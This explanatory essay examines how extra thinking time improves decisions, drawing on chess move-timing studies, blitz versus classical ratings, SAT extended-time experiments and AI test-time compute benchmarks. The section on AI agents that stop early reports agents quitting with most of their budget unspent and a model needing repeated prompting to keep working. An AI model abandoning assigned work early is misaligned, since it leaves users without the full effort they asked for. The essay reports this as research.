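The moves that players think about longest tend to be worse than their quicker moves, which is the opposite of what we might expect if more time helps. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) studied more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 games between professional-level players. They recorded how long each move took and whether it was the engine's first choice, leaving out the first 15 moves of each game, which players often know by heart.

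In classical games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best one. The figure was 13.4 points in rapid and 66.6 in blitz, where a minute is much of a player's total time. Sunde and colleagues sorted the moves in each type of game into ten groups by time spent. The chance of finding the best move fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, and by similar amounts in all three types of game.

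This doesn't mean that players would do better if they moved faster. They think longer about harder positions, where they are also more likely to go wrong. An invented example shows how this can reverse the apparent effect of time:

| Position | Best move found after 10 seconds | Best move found after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 30% | 45% |

Extra time helps in both easy and hard positions. But suppose half the positions are easy, and the player moves quickly in nine out of ten easy positions and slowly in nine out of ten hard ones. The quick moves are then right 84% of the time and the slow ones only 50%. We have to compare different amounts of thought in the same position to find the effect of time.

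To make the comparison fairer, Sunde and colleagues compared moves by the same player in the same game, and adjusted for how much work an engine needs to analyse the position and how far the best move stands out from the next best. The figure for classical games shrank only from 2.3 points to 1.8. They suggest that a position can feel harder to a person than these engine measures indicate. After the same adjustments, players with more time left on the clock also chose better moves. This is closer to evidence of a direct benefit of time, though the extra time was not randomly assigned.

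Regan found the same pattern in games by players rated 2000 to 2200 at a 2024 world championship for senior teams. Their moves made in ten seconds or less had a rating of 3235, well above any human world champion, while those that took 10 to 15 minutes had a rating of 1235. Children under eight at a world youth championship reached 2860 on their fastest moves and fell to about 650 on those that took 5 to 10 minutes. The fastest moves rate so high because they are mostly recaptures, forced replies and other moves that almost anyone would find.

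### When the clock runs out

Players sometimes move quickly because they are running out of time, even when the move is hard, and their play clearly suffers. For their other study, Vidulich and Tsang used eleven world championship matches involving seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received more time. Published records gave the time for each move, usually to the nearest minute.

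The champions averaged over six minutes per move between moves 11 and 20, and less than two minutes just before move 40. Their expected error rose steadily from move 21 to move 40, then fell sharply over the next five moves, once they had more time and slowed down again. If tiredness had caused the rise, the errors should have continued after move 40.

For most of the game, moves that took under a minute had smaller expected errors than slower ones, as in Sunde and colleagues' data. Between moves 36 and 40, the quicker moves had larger expected errors. The champions' quick moves were also worse when they had five minutes or less before the deadline than when they had more. So they were good at recognizing when they could safely move quickly, but made worse moves when a lack of time forced them to.

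Even this isn't a controlled comparison, because a player with little time left has often used it up on difficult positions, and the current position may still be difficult. Regan's senior players show a similar drop. With three minutes or less on the clock, their moves had a rating of 1540, compared with 2175 overall, though the first figure could be off by 280 points.

### First thoughts and second thoughts

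Moxley and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal positions with a laboratory experiment, which Vidulich and Tsang also describe. They gave players up to five minutes to find the best move in each of a series of tactical positions, and asked them to think aloud. They could then compare the first move each player mentioned with the player's final choice in the same position.

Players' final moves were better on average than their first ideas, especially in difficult positions. This held for both a stronger group, with an average rating of 2194, and a weaker one averaging 1836. In easy positions, the stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time and the weaker players 50%. In difficult positions, the figures were 22% and 25%. Extra thought therefore improves even experts' play in difficult positions, where their first ideas are less reliable.

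This experiment is the clearest evidence that thinking itself improves the moves. It didn't measure the gain per doubling, because nobody recorded the players' choices after one minute and again after two. It may also exaggerate the benefit in an ordinary game, because tactical exercises have a solution that calculation can find and many positions in real games don't.

People are also fairly good at deciding when to think. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million Lichess games. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish chose after looking one ply ahead with the move it chose after looking fifteen plies ahead. They defined the benefit of thinking as how much the deeper search's move improved the chance of winning. The benefit is large when the obvious move loses to a hidden attack,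 and zero when both searches give the same move.

Players thought longer about a move when choosing well improved their chance of winning more. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when choosing well added 40 percentage points to that chance than when it added nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.7 seconds. At every game speed, stronger players matched their time to this benefit more closely than weaker players did, so using the clock well seems to be part of chess skill.

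It also gives a reason to expect diminishing returns. If players spend their time first on positions where thinking helps most, extra minutes will mostly go to positions where it helps less. Players are far from perfect at this, though, and can't tell in advance exactly where a deeper search would change their minds.

### Days instead of minutes

None of these measurements covers games slower than classical chess. Correspondence games from before chess engines would be the obvious source, since players had days for each move without computer help. Regan's 2012 collection of ratings goes back to the mid-nineteenth century but contains no correspondence events.

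We can extrapolate from Regan's figures for faster games, but the result depends almost entirely on how the gain per doubling changes. A player who spends two hours on each move instead of two and a half minutes has 48 times as much time, or 5.6 doublings. If each doubling continued to add 93 points, the player would gain about 520 points. But Regan's two intervals imply that each doubling adds about 84% as much as the one before. If that decline continued, the total gain would be about 260 points. Two intervals are far too few to tell which estimate is closer.

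Real correspondence games wouldn't be enough on their own to show how much humans gain from extra time alone. The players could also make up for their limited memory by moving the pieces around on a board, writing down their analysis and looking things up in books.

### How the human gain compares with an engine's

At similar speeds, humans seem to gain more Elo from a doubling of thinking time than Komodo 9.3 did in fastgm's matches. The human times per move in the table are calculated from the game clocks, assuming 60 moves per game.

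| Time per move | Humans, Elo per doubling | Komodo 9.3, Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 seconds | 155 (Lichess) | 93 to 101 |
| 5 to 25 seconds | 144 (Regan) | 59 to 93 |
| 25 to 150 seconds | 93 (Regan) | 51 for the first doubling, then untested |

For the slowest speeds, Laskos extrapolated about 40 points per doubling for Komodo 5 at 40 moves in two hours.

Part of the difference comes from draws, which hold down Komodo's gains but don't directly affect Regan's ratings, because those depend only on the moves. Komodo was also far stronger than any human, and weaker engines gain more from extra time. Fruit 2.1 gained 112 points when its time went from 8 to 16 seconds per move, which is not far from Regan's human figures. Weaker players, human or engine, have more mistakes to correct. So these numbers don't show that human thought makes better use of time than an engine's search.

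The human figures are also much less certain than the engine figures. Fastgm's results have a standard error of about 6 Elo at most, and anyone with the same program can repeat the matches. The Lichess estimate could easily be 50 points too high or too low because the players chose their own handicap. Regan's figures depend on whether his model treats fast and slow games alike. Kasparov's simultaneous matches suggest a smaller effect than either the Lichess estimate or Regan's figures.

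ozziejoe asked how much stronger a player with five minutes must be to break even against one with ten. The best guess is about 150 points, or somewhat less if the player with five minutes makes good use of the opponent's turns. For one hour against two it is roughly 90. Humans do gain most when time is very short, as ozziejoe suspected, but they still seem to gain a good deal at classical speeds.

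A match between a person and a computer would give a cleaner answer. In Empirical Rabbit's *Time Handicap Matches* (2012), the blogger proposes setting an engine to a fixed strength and making it reply within about a second, so that the human has no chance to think on its clock. The human would then alternate between 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes per move. Vidulich and Tsang suggest a similar setup. If s₁ is the human's score with the shorter time per move and s₂ the score with x times as much, then

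Elo per doubling = 400 × log10([s₂ / (1 − s₂)] ÷ [s₁ / (1 − s₁)]) / log2(x)

The post's final formula divides by x, but it should divide by the logarithm of x. If doubling the time raised the score from 50% to 64%, for example, the gain would be 100 Elo. To measure that gain with a standard error of about 25 Elo, the human would have to play roughly 400 games at each speed. At 40 moves per game, comparing one minute per move with two would take 800 hours of thinking, and the player's skill would have to stay constant throughout.

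## Are the best classical players also the best blitz players?

Players who win slow games also tend to win fast ones, though the order changes quite a lot among the world's best. A player can lose a great deal of strength at blitz and still finish first if everyone else loses as much. The overlap is therefore not enough to conclude, as some psychologists have, that experts rely mainly on fast recognition and need little time to think.

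### Blitz results as a test of fast thinking

Gobet and Simon argued from Kasparov's simultaneous matches that experts rely mainly on recognition. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) tested a similar idea with five-minute games, which leave little time to calculate. If players differ in skill mainly because some recognize good moves better than others, their blitz results should closely follow their ordinary ratings.

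Burns used three samples of blitz tournaments, in which players had less than 5% of the normal time. A player's rank in blitz accounted for 64 to 81% of the variance in rank by standard rating, Vidulich and Tsang report. The correlation is the square root of that share, so it was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the two ranks rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means they have no such relationship. Burns concluded that differences in skill rest largely on fast processes such as recognition, though he also called search "undoubtedly important".

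Even with a correlation of 0.9, many players are noticeably better or worse at blitz than their classical strength predicts. Suppose players' strength has a standard deviation of 300 Elo at both speeds. The typical error in predicting a player's blitz strength from classical strength would then be 300 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 130 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the error would be 180 points.

Vidulich and Tsang object that 19 to 36% of the variance remains unexplained. Slow thinking can't account for all of that, because luck also lowers the correlation. Even 30 rated blitz games, the most FIDE allows in a day, leave a standard error of about 60 Elo. The correlation between players' underlying abilities is probably higher than the one between their ratings and their results in a single tournament.

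A better objection is that blitz doesn't isolate recognition. Chang and Lane, whose work Vidulich and Tsang review, compared blitz players rated 1600 to 1699 with others rated 2300 to 2397. Both groups, especially the stronger one, spent considerable time on a few moves. The stronger players' blunders also tended to be ones that only deeper calculation would have exposed. So blitz players still search, and some of the skill Burns measured may be skill at searching quickly.

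Even if blitz measured only pattern recognition, the correlation between blitz and classical results wouldn't show how much classical games depend on recognition. Years of practice probably improve both recognition and calculation. If the players who are best at one are usually best at the other, blitz results will predict classical results even where calculation decides the classical games.

### Do faster games bring players closer together?

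Burns also predicted that reducing the time for search would make players more equal, but less so among strong players. His tournament data supported both predictions. The second fits the idea that experts depend more on recognition, so their play suffers less when they have less time to search.

*Time pressure, skill, and move quality in chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) had already given that idea some support. In its experiment, only the club players seemed to play worse in blitz. But its scoring of moves was unreliable, and each group had only three players. Even if blitz affected masters and club players equally, the masters would have the three smallest declines of the six one time in twenty by chance.

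Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, used far more games to test the idea that strong players rely mainly on fast recognition. Differences in skill predicted results less well as time controls became shorter, both among players of various strengths on an online chess server and in world championship matches. If the idea were right, strong players should have kept or increased their advantage. The researchers concluded that slow processes, such as calculation, are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

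The online games are probably the better evidence. Players in a world championship match are usually close in strength, so their ratings are little help in predicting the winner at any speed. But online blitz players sometimes lose by running out of time or moving a piece to the wrong square, which would make the results less predictable even if extra thinking time helped everyone equally.

Sigman et al. (2010), in *Response time in rapid chess*, accept that ratings from normal play predict results less well in faster games. They think time pressure makes rapid recognition more important, but also point out that even grandmasters make more errors with less time. More frequent errors could help the weaker player even if the stronger one has better intuition.

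Weaker engines generally gain more Elo from extra time than stronger ones, partly because they draw less, so we expect shorter games to widen the gaps between engines. Humans seem to differ, which may be partly because stronger players make better use of their time, as Russek and colleagues found.

Burns found that the same people do well at both speeds, and van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas found that they win less reliably when the games are fast. These findings are compatible. Suppose every gap in strength shrinks by 30% at blitz. A player who leads by 200 points in slow games then leads by 140 in fast ones, and the expected score falls from 76% to 69%. The correlation between slow and fast strength is still 1, because every gap has shrunk in the same proportion.

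### The top twenty at three speeds

FIDE's current lists let us directly compare individual players' classical and blitz ratings. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Seven, 2026) proposes a formula for combining a player's classical, rapid and blitz ratings into one, and gives the ratings of the top twenty players by that formula in April 2026. The table shows seven of these players and the average for all twenty.

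| Player | Classical | Rapid | Blitz | Blitz minus classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen | 2840 | 2832 | 2869 | +29 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2792 | 2742 | 2838 | +46 |
| Fabiano Caruana | 2788 | 2727 | 2749 | −39 |
| Javokhir Sindarov | 2776 | 2727 | 2662 | −114 |
| Anish Giri | 2767 | 2689 | 2666 | −101 |
| Daniil Dubov | 2654 | 2687 | 2792 | +138 |
| Vladislav Artemiev | 2641 | 2735 | 2733 | +92 |
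| Average of the twenty | 2740 | 2719 | 2754 | +14 |

Carlsen has the highest rating at every speed, and Nakamura is second in both classical and blitz. Below them, the order changes a great deal. Sindarov is fifth in the world at classical chess but has the lowest blitz rating of the twenty. Dubov is 59th at classical chess, but only four of the twenty have a higher blitz rating than he does.

Across the twenty players, the correlation between classical and blitz ratings is only 0.27, and without Carlsen it is 0.02. Most of the apparent conflict with Burns comes from range restriction. A correlation falls among people who are nearly equal on one of the measures, because their individual quirks are then large compared with their differences on that measure. Height, for example, could matter a lot in basketball and still predict little among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

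We can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a player's blitz rating is the classical rating plus a personal deviation that has nothing to do with the classical rating. If s is the standard deviation of the classical ratings and d is that of the personal deviations, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + d²)

Among the twenty players, the difference between blitz and classical ratings has a standard deviation, d, of about 60 points. With the same d, the correlation between the two ratings would be 0.98 in a wide population where the standard deviation of classical ratings, s, is 300. Among the twenty, the correlation falls to 0.62 because s is only 48.

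The way the twenty players were chosen lowers the correlation further. A player with a modest classical rating gets into the table only by being unusually good at faster chess, as Dubov and Artemiev are. A strong classical player who is weak at faster chess can miss the table, and the world's seventh-ranked classical player isn't in it. This selection introduces a negative correlation between classical and blitz strength, which partly cancels the real relationship. The sample is also small, so the correlation has a standard error of about 0.2.

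The 0.98 correlation isn't an estimate for chess players in general, because amateurs may vary more between speeds than grandmasters do. A correlation of 0.9 in the wide population would require personal deviations of about 145 points, and one of 0.8 would require about 225. Either way, a correlation near zero among the world's best players isn't evidence that blitz and classical chess require different abilities.

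### Why the lists can't be subtracted

The twenty players' average blitz rating is 14 points higher than their average classical rating and 35 points higher than their average rapid rating. Subtracting one list from another would wrongly imply that grandmasters play best with five minutes on the clock and worst with half an hour. In Vidulich and Tsang's comparison, grandmasters made clearly worse moves in blitz.

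Subtracting a player's blitz rating from their standard rating doesn't measure how much strength they lose at blitz, because each list has its own zero point. FIDE's regulations describe the rating scale as "an arbitrary one". Players with a standard rating carry it into their first rapid or blitz tournament, so the lists start out connected. After that, each list reflects only results at its own speed, so it doesn't show a loss of strength that all players share.

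The zero point can also move without anyone playing better or worse. In 2024 FIDE raised ratings below 2000 by 40% of their distance from 2000, so a player rated 1600 went to 1760 without playing a game. If FIDE made a correction like that on only one list, the difference between that player's ratings would change by 160 points. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, vladchess explains that the 2024 change was a one-time correction for ratings that had drifted downwards. He found that the average standard rating then fell by about one point a month over the next year or so, even though more people were playing. He also argues that an 1800 player in Sri Lanka may be much stronger than an 1800 player in Denmark, since the two rarely meet the same opponents. So even two ratings on the same list may not be fully comparable.

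We can still compare the gap between two players on one list with their gap on another, because each list's zero point cancels when we subtract one player's rating from the other's. Carlsen leads Gukesh Dommaraju, who won the world championship in 2024, by 108 points in classical chess, 140 in rapid and 223 in blitz. These gaps correspond to expected scores for Carlsen of 65%, 69% and 78%. Relative to Carlsen, Gukesh is 115 points weaker at blitz than at classical chess. But we can't tell from the lists whether Carlsen loses 100 points at blitz and Gukesh 215, or Carlsen 500 and Gukesh 615.

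### A perfect correlation with a large loss

A correlation has the same limitation, because it doesn't change if every player gains or loses the same amount. The table below shows four invented players and two ways blitz could affect their strength.

| Player | Slow games | Blitz, if everyone loses 200 points | Blitz, if only the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 2200 | 2300 |
| B | 2300 | 2100 | 2100 |
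| C | 2200 | 2000 | 2400 |
| D | 2100 | 1900 | 2200 |
| Average | 2250 | 2050 | 2250 |

If every player lost 200 Elo points in blitz, the correlation between classical and blitz strength would still be 1. Blitz tournaments would have the same expected results as classical ones, but a player with blitz time would score only about 24% against an equally skilled opponent with classical time. If blitz instead shuffled the players' ratings at random, the correlation would be about 0, even though their average strength would stay the same.

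Engines' ratings at two speeds can be highly correlated even when extra time makes the engines much stronger, as Schröder's tests of eleven engines show. If we treat each engine's list rating as its strength at one second per move, and add the points it gained from having sixteen seconds instead, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is about 0.98. Yet the extra time added between 112 and 471 points to each engine's rating.

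Ranks, which Burns used, are an even poorer measure of the size of a loss. Kasparov's drop of about 100 points in simultaneous matches would have taken the world's best player to about 60th place in 2007, but van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas note that it would have taken him only to about tenth at the time of the matches. The same loss meant a bigger fall in rank in 2007 because more players were within 100 points of first place.

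### What fast and slow chess have in common

The correlations support the claim that ability at fast and slow chess largely comes from the same source. Seven shows how this could have been false by inventing three players. Each is rated 2800 at one speed, 2400 at another and 2000 at a third, but the order of speeds differs for each player. If the speed of each game is chosen at random, the first player is a 61% favourite over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, so no single rating could describe their strength. If real players were like this, it would make little sense to call someone a strong chess player without saying at what speed. In practice, some rating systems use fast games as evidence about slow ones. According to Seven, the Universal Rating System estimates a player's classical strength from results at several time controls.

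Strength in both classical and blitz chess could come from knowledge of openings and endgames, accurate judgment of positions, and the ability to calculate quickly without mistakes, alongside or instead of the pattern recognition Burns proposed.

Fast and slow games also differ in ways that ratings don't capture. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) measured how many pieces attack, defend and restrict one another at each point in a game. They added up this "tension" over the whole game and compared players of similar ratings at different speeds. The total was slightly higher in rapid than in blitz, and clearly highest in classical. Longer games may explain some of the difference, because the total grows with every move. But Cerioli, Lee and Servedio also suggest that people can manage more complicated positions when they have more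 time. If so, strong players rely on much of the same ability at both speeds, but extra time lets them use it on harder problems.

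## What does extra time buy outside chess?

In chess, each further gain of 100 Elo points requires multiplying the thinking time. Weather forecasts and some tests of AI models follow a similar pattern, but others don't, and the gain depends partly on what we increase. A person can spend more hours on a problem. A program can run longer on the same computer, or its owners can give it more total computing power through faster chips, more chips or many copies. For a chess engine on a single core, running time and computing power are nearly the same thing. But a thousand copies running at the same time for one hour use a thousand hours of computing.

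### Computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records on the performance and computing power of computer systems. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of that line gives the average gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, and the last column converts this to the gain per doubling.

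| Field | Measure | Data points | Gain from 10 times the power | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo | 31 | 242 | 73 |
| Go | Elo | 104 | 246 | 74 |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F less | 0.1°F less |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Successful exploratory wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points |

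After chess, the evidence is firmest for weather forecasting. The average error of the US weather agency's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while its computing power grew about 50% a year. The error fell 0.33°F for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, removing one more degree would take about 1,000 times as much. Improvement takes this much computing partly because forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

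The chess figure of 73 Elo per doubling is close to the 70 that engine testers often quote, but it includes some of the gains from better software. Fastgm gave one version of Komodo more time and changed nothing else. Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to data on programs from 1957 to 2019, and the later programs had better software as well as faster computers. They acknowledge that their estimate implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computing power.

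By the paper's own averages, chess programs improved by 37.6 Elo per year while their computing power grew by 38% per year, or a little under half a doubling. If half of that improvement came from software that would have helped just as much on an old computer, a doubling of computing power would be worth only about 40 Elo, but the graph would look the same. Hippke's rough estimate was 36 Elo per doubling for the old engine Rebel, whose software stayed the same while the hardware changed.

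Better software may also explain why a straight line fits so well over a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power, even though Komodo's gain per doubling fell by almost two thirds over a 256-fold increase in thinking time. Each program runs into diminishing returns, and programmers then replace it with one that makes better use of newer computers.

Thompson and colleagues point to experiments within each field to show that computing power causes the improvements. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two and see whether the forecast improves. These experiments are good evidence that computing power helps, but the slopes in the table don't come from them.

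The other three slopes are less reliable than they appear in the first column of gains. In Go, computing power accounts for only half of the variation between programs, and a new search method made them much stronger in 2006. The protein-folding line is based on five systems, including AlphaFold 1 and 2. For BP, Thompson and colleagues estimate that drilling success would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year without more computing, because the easy wells run out. BP's computing power grew by 70% a year, which adds about 10 points a year according to their slope. These two large trends nearly cancel out, so they are hard to separate. The gain also can't continue for long, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

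### Half as much time again on the SAT

The best evidence on what a person gains from extra hours comes from exams, though it covers only minutes. The SAT is an American college admission test with mathematics and verbal scores, each from 200 to 800. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (*Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, 2003) removed questions from a 30-minute section that didn't count towards students' results. Students had 17 mathematics questions instead of 25, or 23 verbal questions instead of 35, which gave them about one and a half times as long per question. The researchers compared scores on the questions that both versions shared.

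Students gained less than 30 points in mathematics and less than 10 in the verbal section from the extra time. High scorers tended to benefit more, and students with scores of 400 or lower didn't benefit at all. Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT* describes a related analysis of about 100,000 test-takers. Howard Wainer, Bridgeman and colleagues estimated that high scorers would gain almost 35 mathematics points from 50% more time, but found no significant trend in the verbal section.

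A gain of 30 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation of mathematics scores, which was 110. In chess, having 50% more time is 0.58 of a doubling, which would gain a human player 54 to 84 Elo at the rates Regan's figures imply. If players' ratings have a standard deviation of 300, this is also about a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison is very rough, but it gives no reason to think chess players gain unusually little from extra time.

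*The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* (Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2005) randomly assigned 1,929 students to answer the same questions in the standard time, one and a half times as much, or twice as much. Among students without learning disabilities, those of middle ability gained about 43 mathematics points from time and a half. The lowest third by ability gained nothing from time and a half, and only a small, statistically uncertain amount from double time.

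Students of middle and high ability did worse with double time than with time and a half. Mandinach and colleagues conclude that too much time may be harmful, but the two groups also differed in how they could divide their time. In the time-and-a-half group that scored higher, each section had its own time limit. Students with double time had one three-hour block to divide as they liked, so some may have divided it badly. The students' scores also didn't go to colleges, so they had less reason to keep working.

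Weaker chess engines usually gain more from extra time than stronger ones, but on the SAT, stronger students gain more. A weak engine already has a method that works and can use the time to search deeper, whereas a student who doesn't know how to set up an equation may have no method to use. This is even clearer with vocabulary questions, where Mandinach and colleagues note that extra time probably won't help students who don't know a word.

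The exam results don't show whether further gains would require multiplying the time again, because no one had more than twice the standard amount. Exams also have a maximum score, so extra time can't help a student who has already answered every question correctly.

### AI agents that stop early

Some AI agents now work on a single task for hours or days, using a language model to write code, run it and decide what to do next. We can therefore test them with different running times. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) describes such a test of its agent Malena, which builds machine-learning systems.

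Malena's results improved steadily as its time limit increased. After the same number of hours, the agent's results differed depending on its total time limit, which suggests that it explores more when its limit is longer. The score can't fall during a run because the test counts Malena's best submission so far, even if the agent couldn't have identified it as the best.

Extra time doesn't help an agent that stops working early. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One considered six approaches and ruled each out within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never changed its approach again. In another benchmark, testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. These results may reflect how an agent manages its time more than what it could have achieved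 with that time.

### More computation for the same model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it can write out long reasoning before it answers. Writing more tokens takes more test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses on one problem. If the model writes the tokens one after another, this also takes longer.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token limits mostly ten to a thousand times higher than usual. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual limits on FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and TerminalBench (tasks carried out on a computer). Gains were weaker on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token budgets, because they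 could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

Two features of the test help explain the gains. The models could submit many answers, and in one version they learned whether each answer was right and stopped when it was. Few real problems come with such a check. McFadyen and colleagues also limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call, the length at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks, so the extra tokens mostly went to more steps and more attempts rather than to one longer chain of reasoning.

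*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that, as computation increased, accuracy levelled off early on school mathematics and much later on competition problems. It concluded that computation "cannot bridge the gap" when a problem is too complex for the model. But this is weak evidence about what one model gains from more time, because the paper compared 19 different models, each answering in a single pass. The models that used more computation may also have been larger or better trained.

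Part of any levelling off also comes from the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink near the top. Draws shrink Elo gains in chess in a similar way. If we treat accuracy as a match score in the Elo formula, going from 50% to 51% is worth 7 points, while going from 98% to 99% is worth about 120.

### Thirty-two attempts with GPT-5

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI measured how much repeated attempts help by having GPT-5 attempt 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times each. The last column of the table applies the same Elo conversion to the share of problems solved.

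| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Gain, percentage points | Gain, converted to Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | | |
| 2 | 101 | 5.4 | 44 |
| 4 | 114 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 8 | 123 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 16 | 130 | 2.1 | 17 |
| 32 | 134 | 1.5 | 10 |

The gain shrinks about as fast on either scale, so the 100% limit doesn't explain the decline. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than half of the problems this way, though it couldn't rule out very slow further growth. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

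These attempts added computing power without letting GPT-5 think longer about a problem. Each started from scratch, whereas a chess engine with more time builds on the search it has already done. The limit of one half also applies only to GPT-5, and McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can make better use of a large computing budget.

Epoch AI gives a simple model of why some problems take so many attempts. If a solution has ten steps and the solver gets each one right with probability p, one attempt succeeds with probability p¹⁰. The table shows how many attempts the solver needs for at least a 50% chance of solving the problem.

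| Chance of getting each step right | Chance per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 710 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | about 7 billion |
| 0% on any one step | 0 | no number is enough |

A solver that gets 90% of steps right instead of 50% needs hundreds of times fewer attempts. The model overestimates the number of attempts for a solver that can check each step and go back, because that solver would only have to repeat the step that failed. But even that solver can't finish if it will never find one of the steps.

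### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More thinking time never made a chess engine weaker in the tests described earlier, but it can make a language model less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks in which this happens for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, is given irrelevant statements about probability, and then has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little reasoning, but only 85 to 90% with long reasoning, because it tried to use the irrelevant numbers in its answer.

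Gema and colleagues tested how longer reasoning affects accuracy in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also had each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. In the second test, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. This drop disappeared when they asked for more or less reasoning instead.

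The two tests can give different results for the same reason that chess players' slow moves are usually worse. Confusion may cause a model both to write a longer answer and to get it wrong. On logic puzzles, for example, OpenAI's o3 was less accurate in its longer answers, but asking it to reason more had no clear effect. Claude Opus 4 got better at the puzzles when asked to reason more. Its decline on the counting questions is stronger evidence of harm because it appeared in both tests.

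These results come from 2025 models answering questions chosen to mislead them, and the models' accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. Still, the results show that extra reasoning helps only if the model can tell a better answer from a worse one. A chess engine that searches deeper corrects its earlier judgment by examining the moves that follow, whereas a model gets no such correction from rereading an irrelevant sentence.

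### Sixty-eight open mathematics problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a harder test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

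GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, solved two of the 68, in 15 and 16 hours, while four other models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions.

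A pricing error provides a cleaner comparison. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) explains that Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices and used those of a cheaper model, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. In that run, Astra had solved two problems by $300 and solved a third at $405. A little less than a doubling of the budget therefore added one solution, which is far too little data to estimate a rate.

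The problems differed greatly in how much the extra attempts helped:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. If an average attempt had even a 2% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3% of the time. But Astra tried each problem only two to five times, so it might still be able to solve a few of them.

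Some failures may also have come from writing the proof in Lean. Mathematicians needed 1.2 million lines of code to translate an earlier 18-page AI proof, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. More time could help a lot with work like that, even if it didn't help a model find the idea for a proof.

The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So AI soon solved at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve within these budgets. Without knowing how much computation OpenAI used, we can't say whether a more capable model or a larger budget made the difference.

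### Where extra time pays

The table sorts these cases by what happened within the range that researchers tested.

| Result | Case | What increased |
|---|---|---|
| Kept improving | Weather forecasts | Computing power, with better software |
| Kept improving | Malena on machine-learning tasks | Running time |
| Kept improving | Recent models on FrontierMath and TerminalBench | Computing power per attempt |
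| Levelled off | SAT mathematics, middle and high scorers | A person's time |
| Levelled off | GPT-5 on FrontierMath | Number of attempts |
| No clear gain | SAT, lowest scorers | A person's time |
| No clear gain | Ten unsolved FrontierMath problems | Number of attempts |
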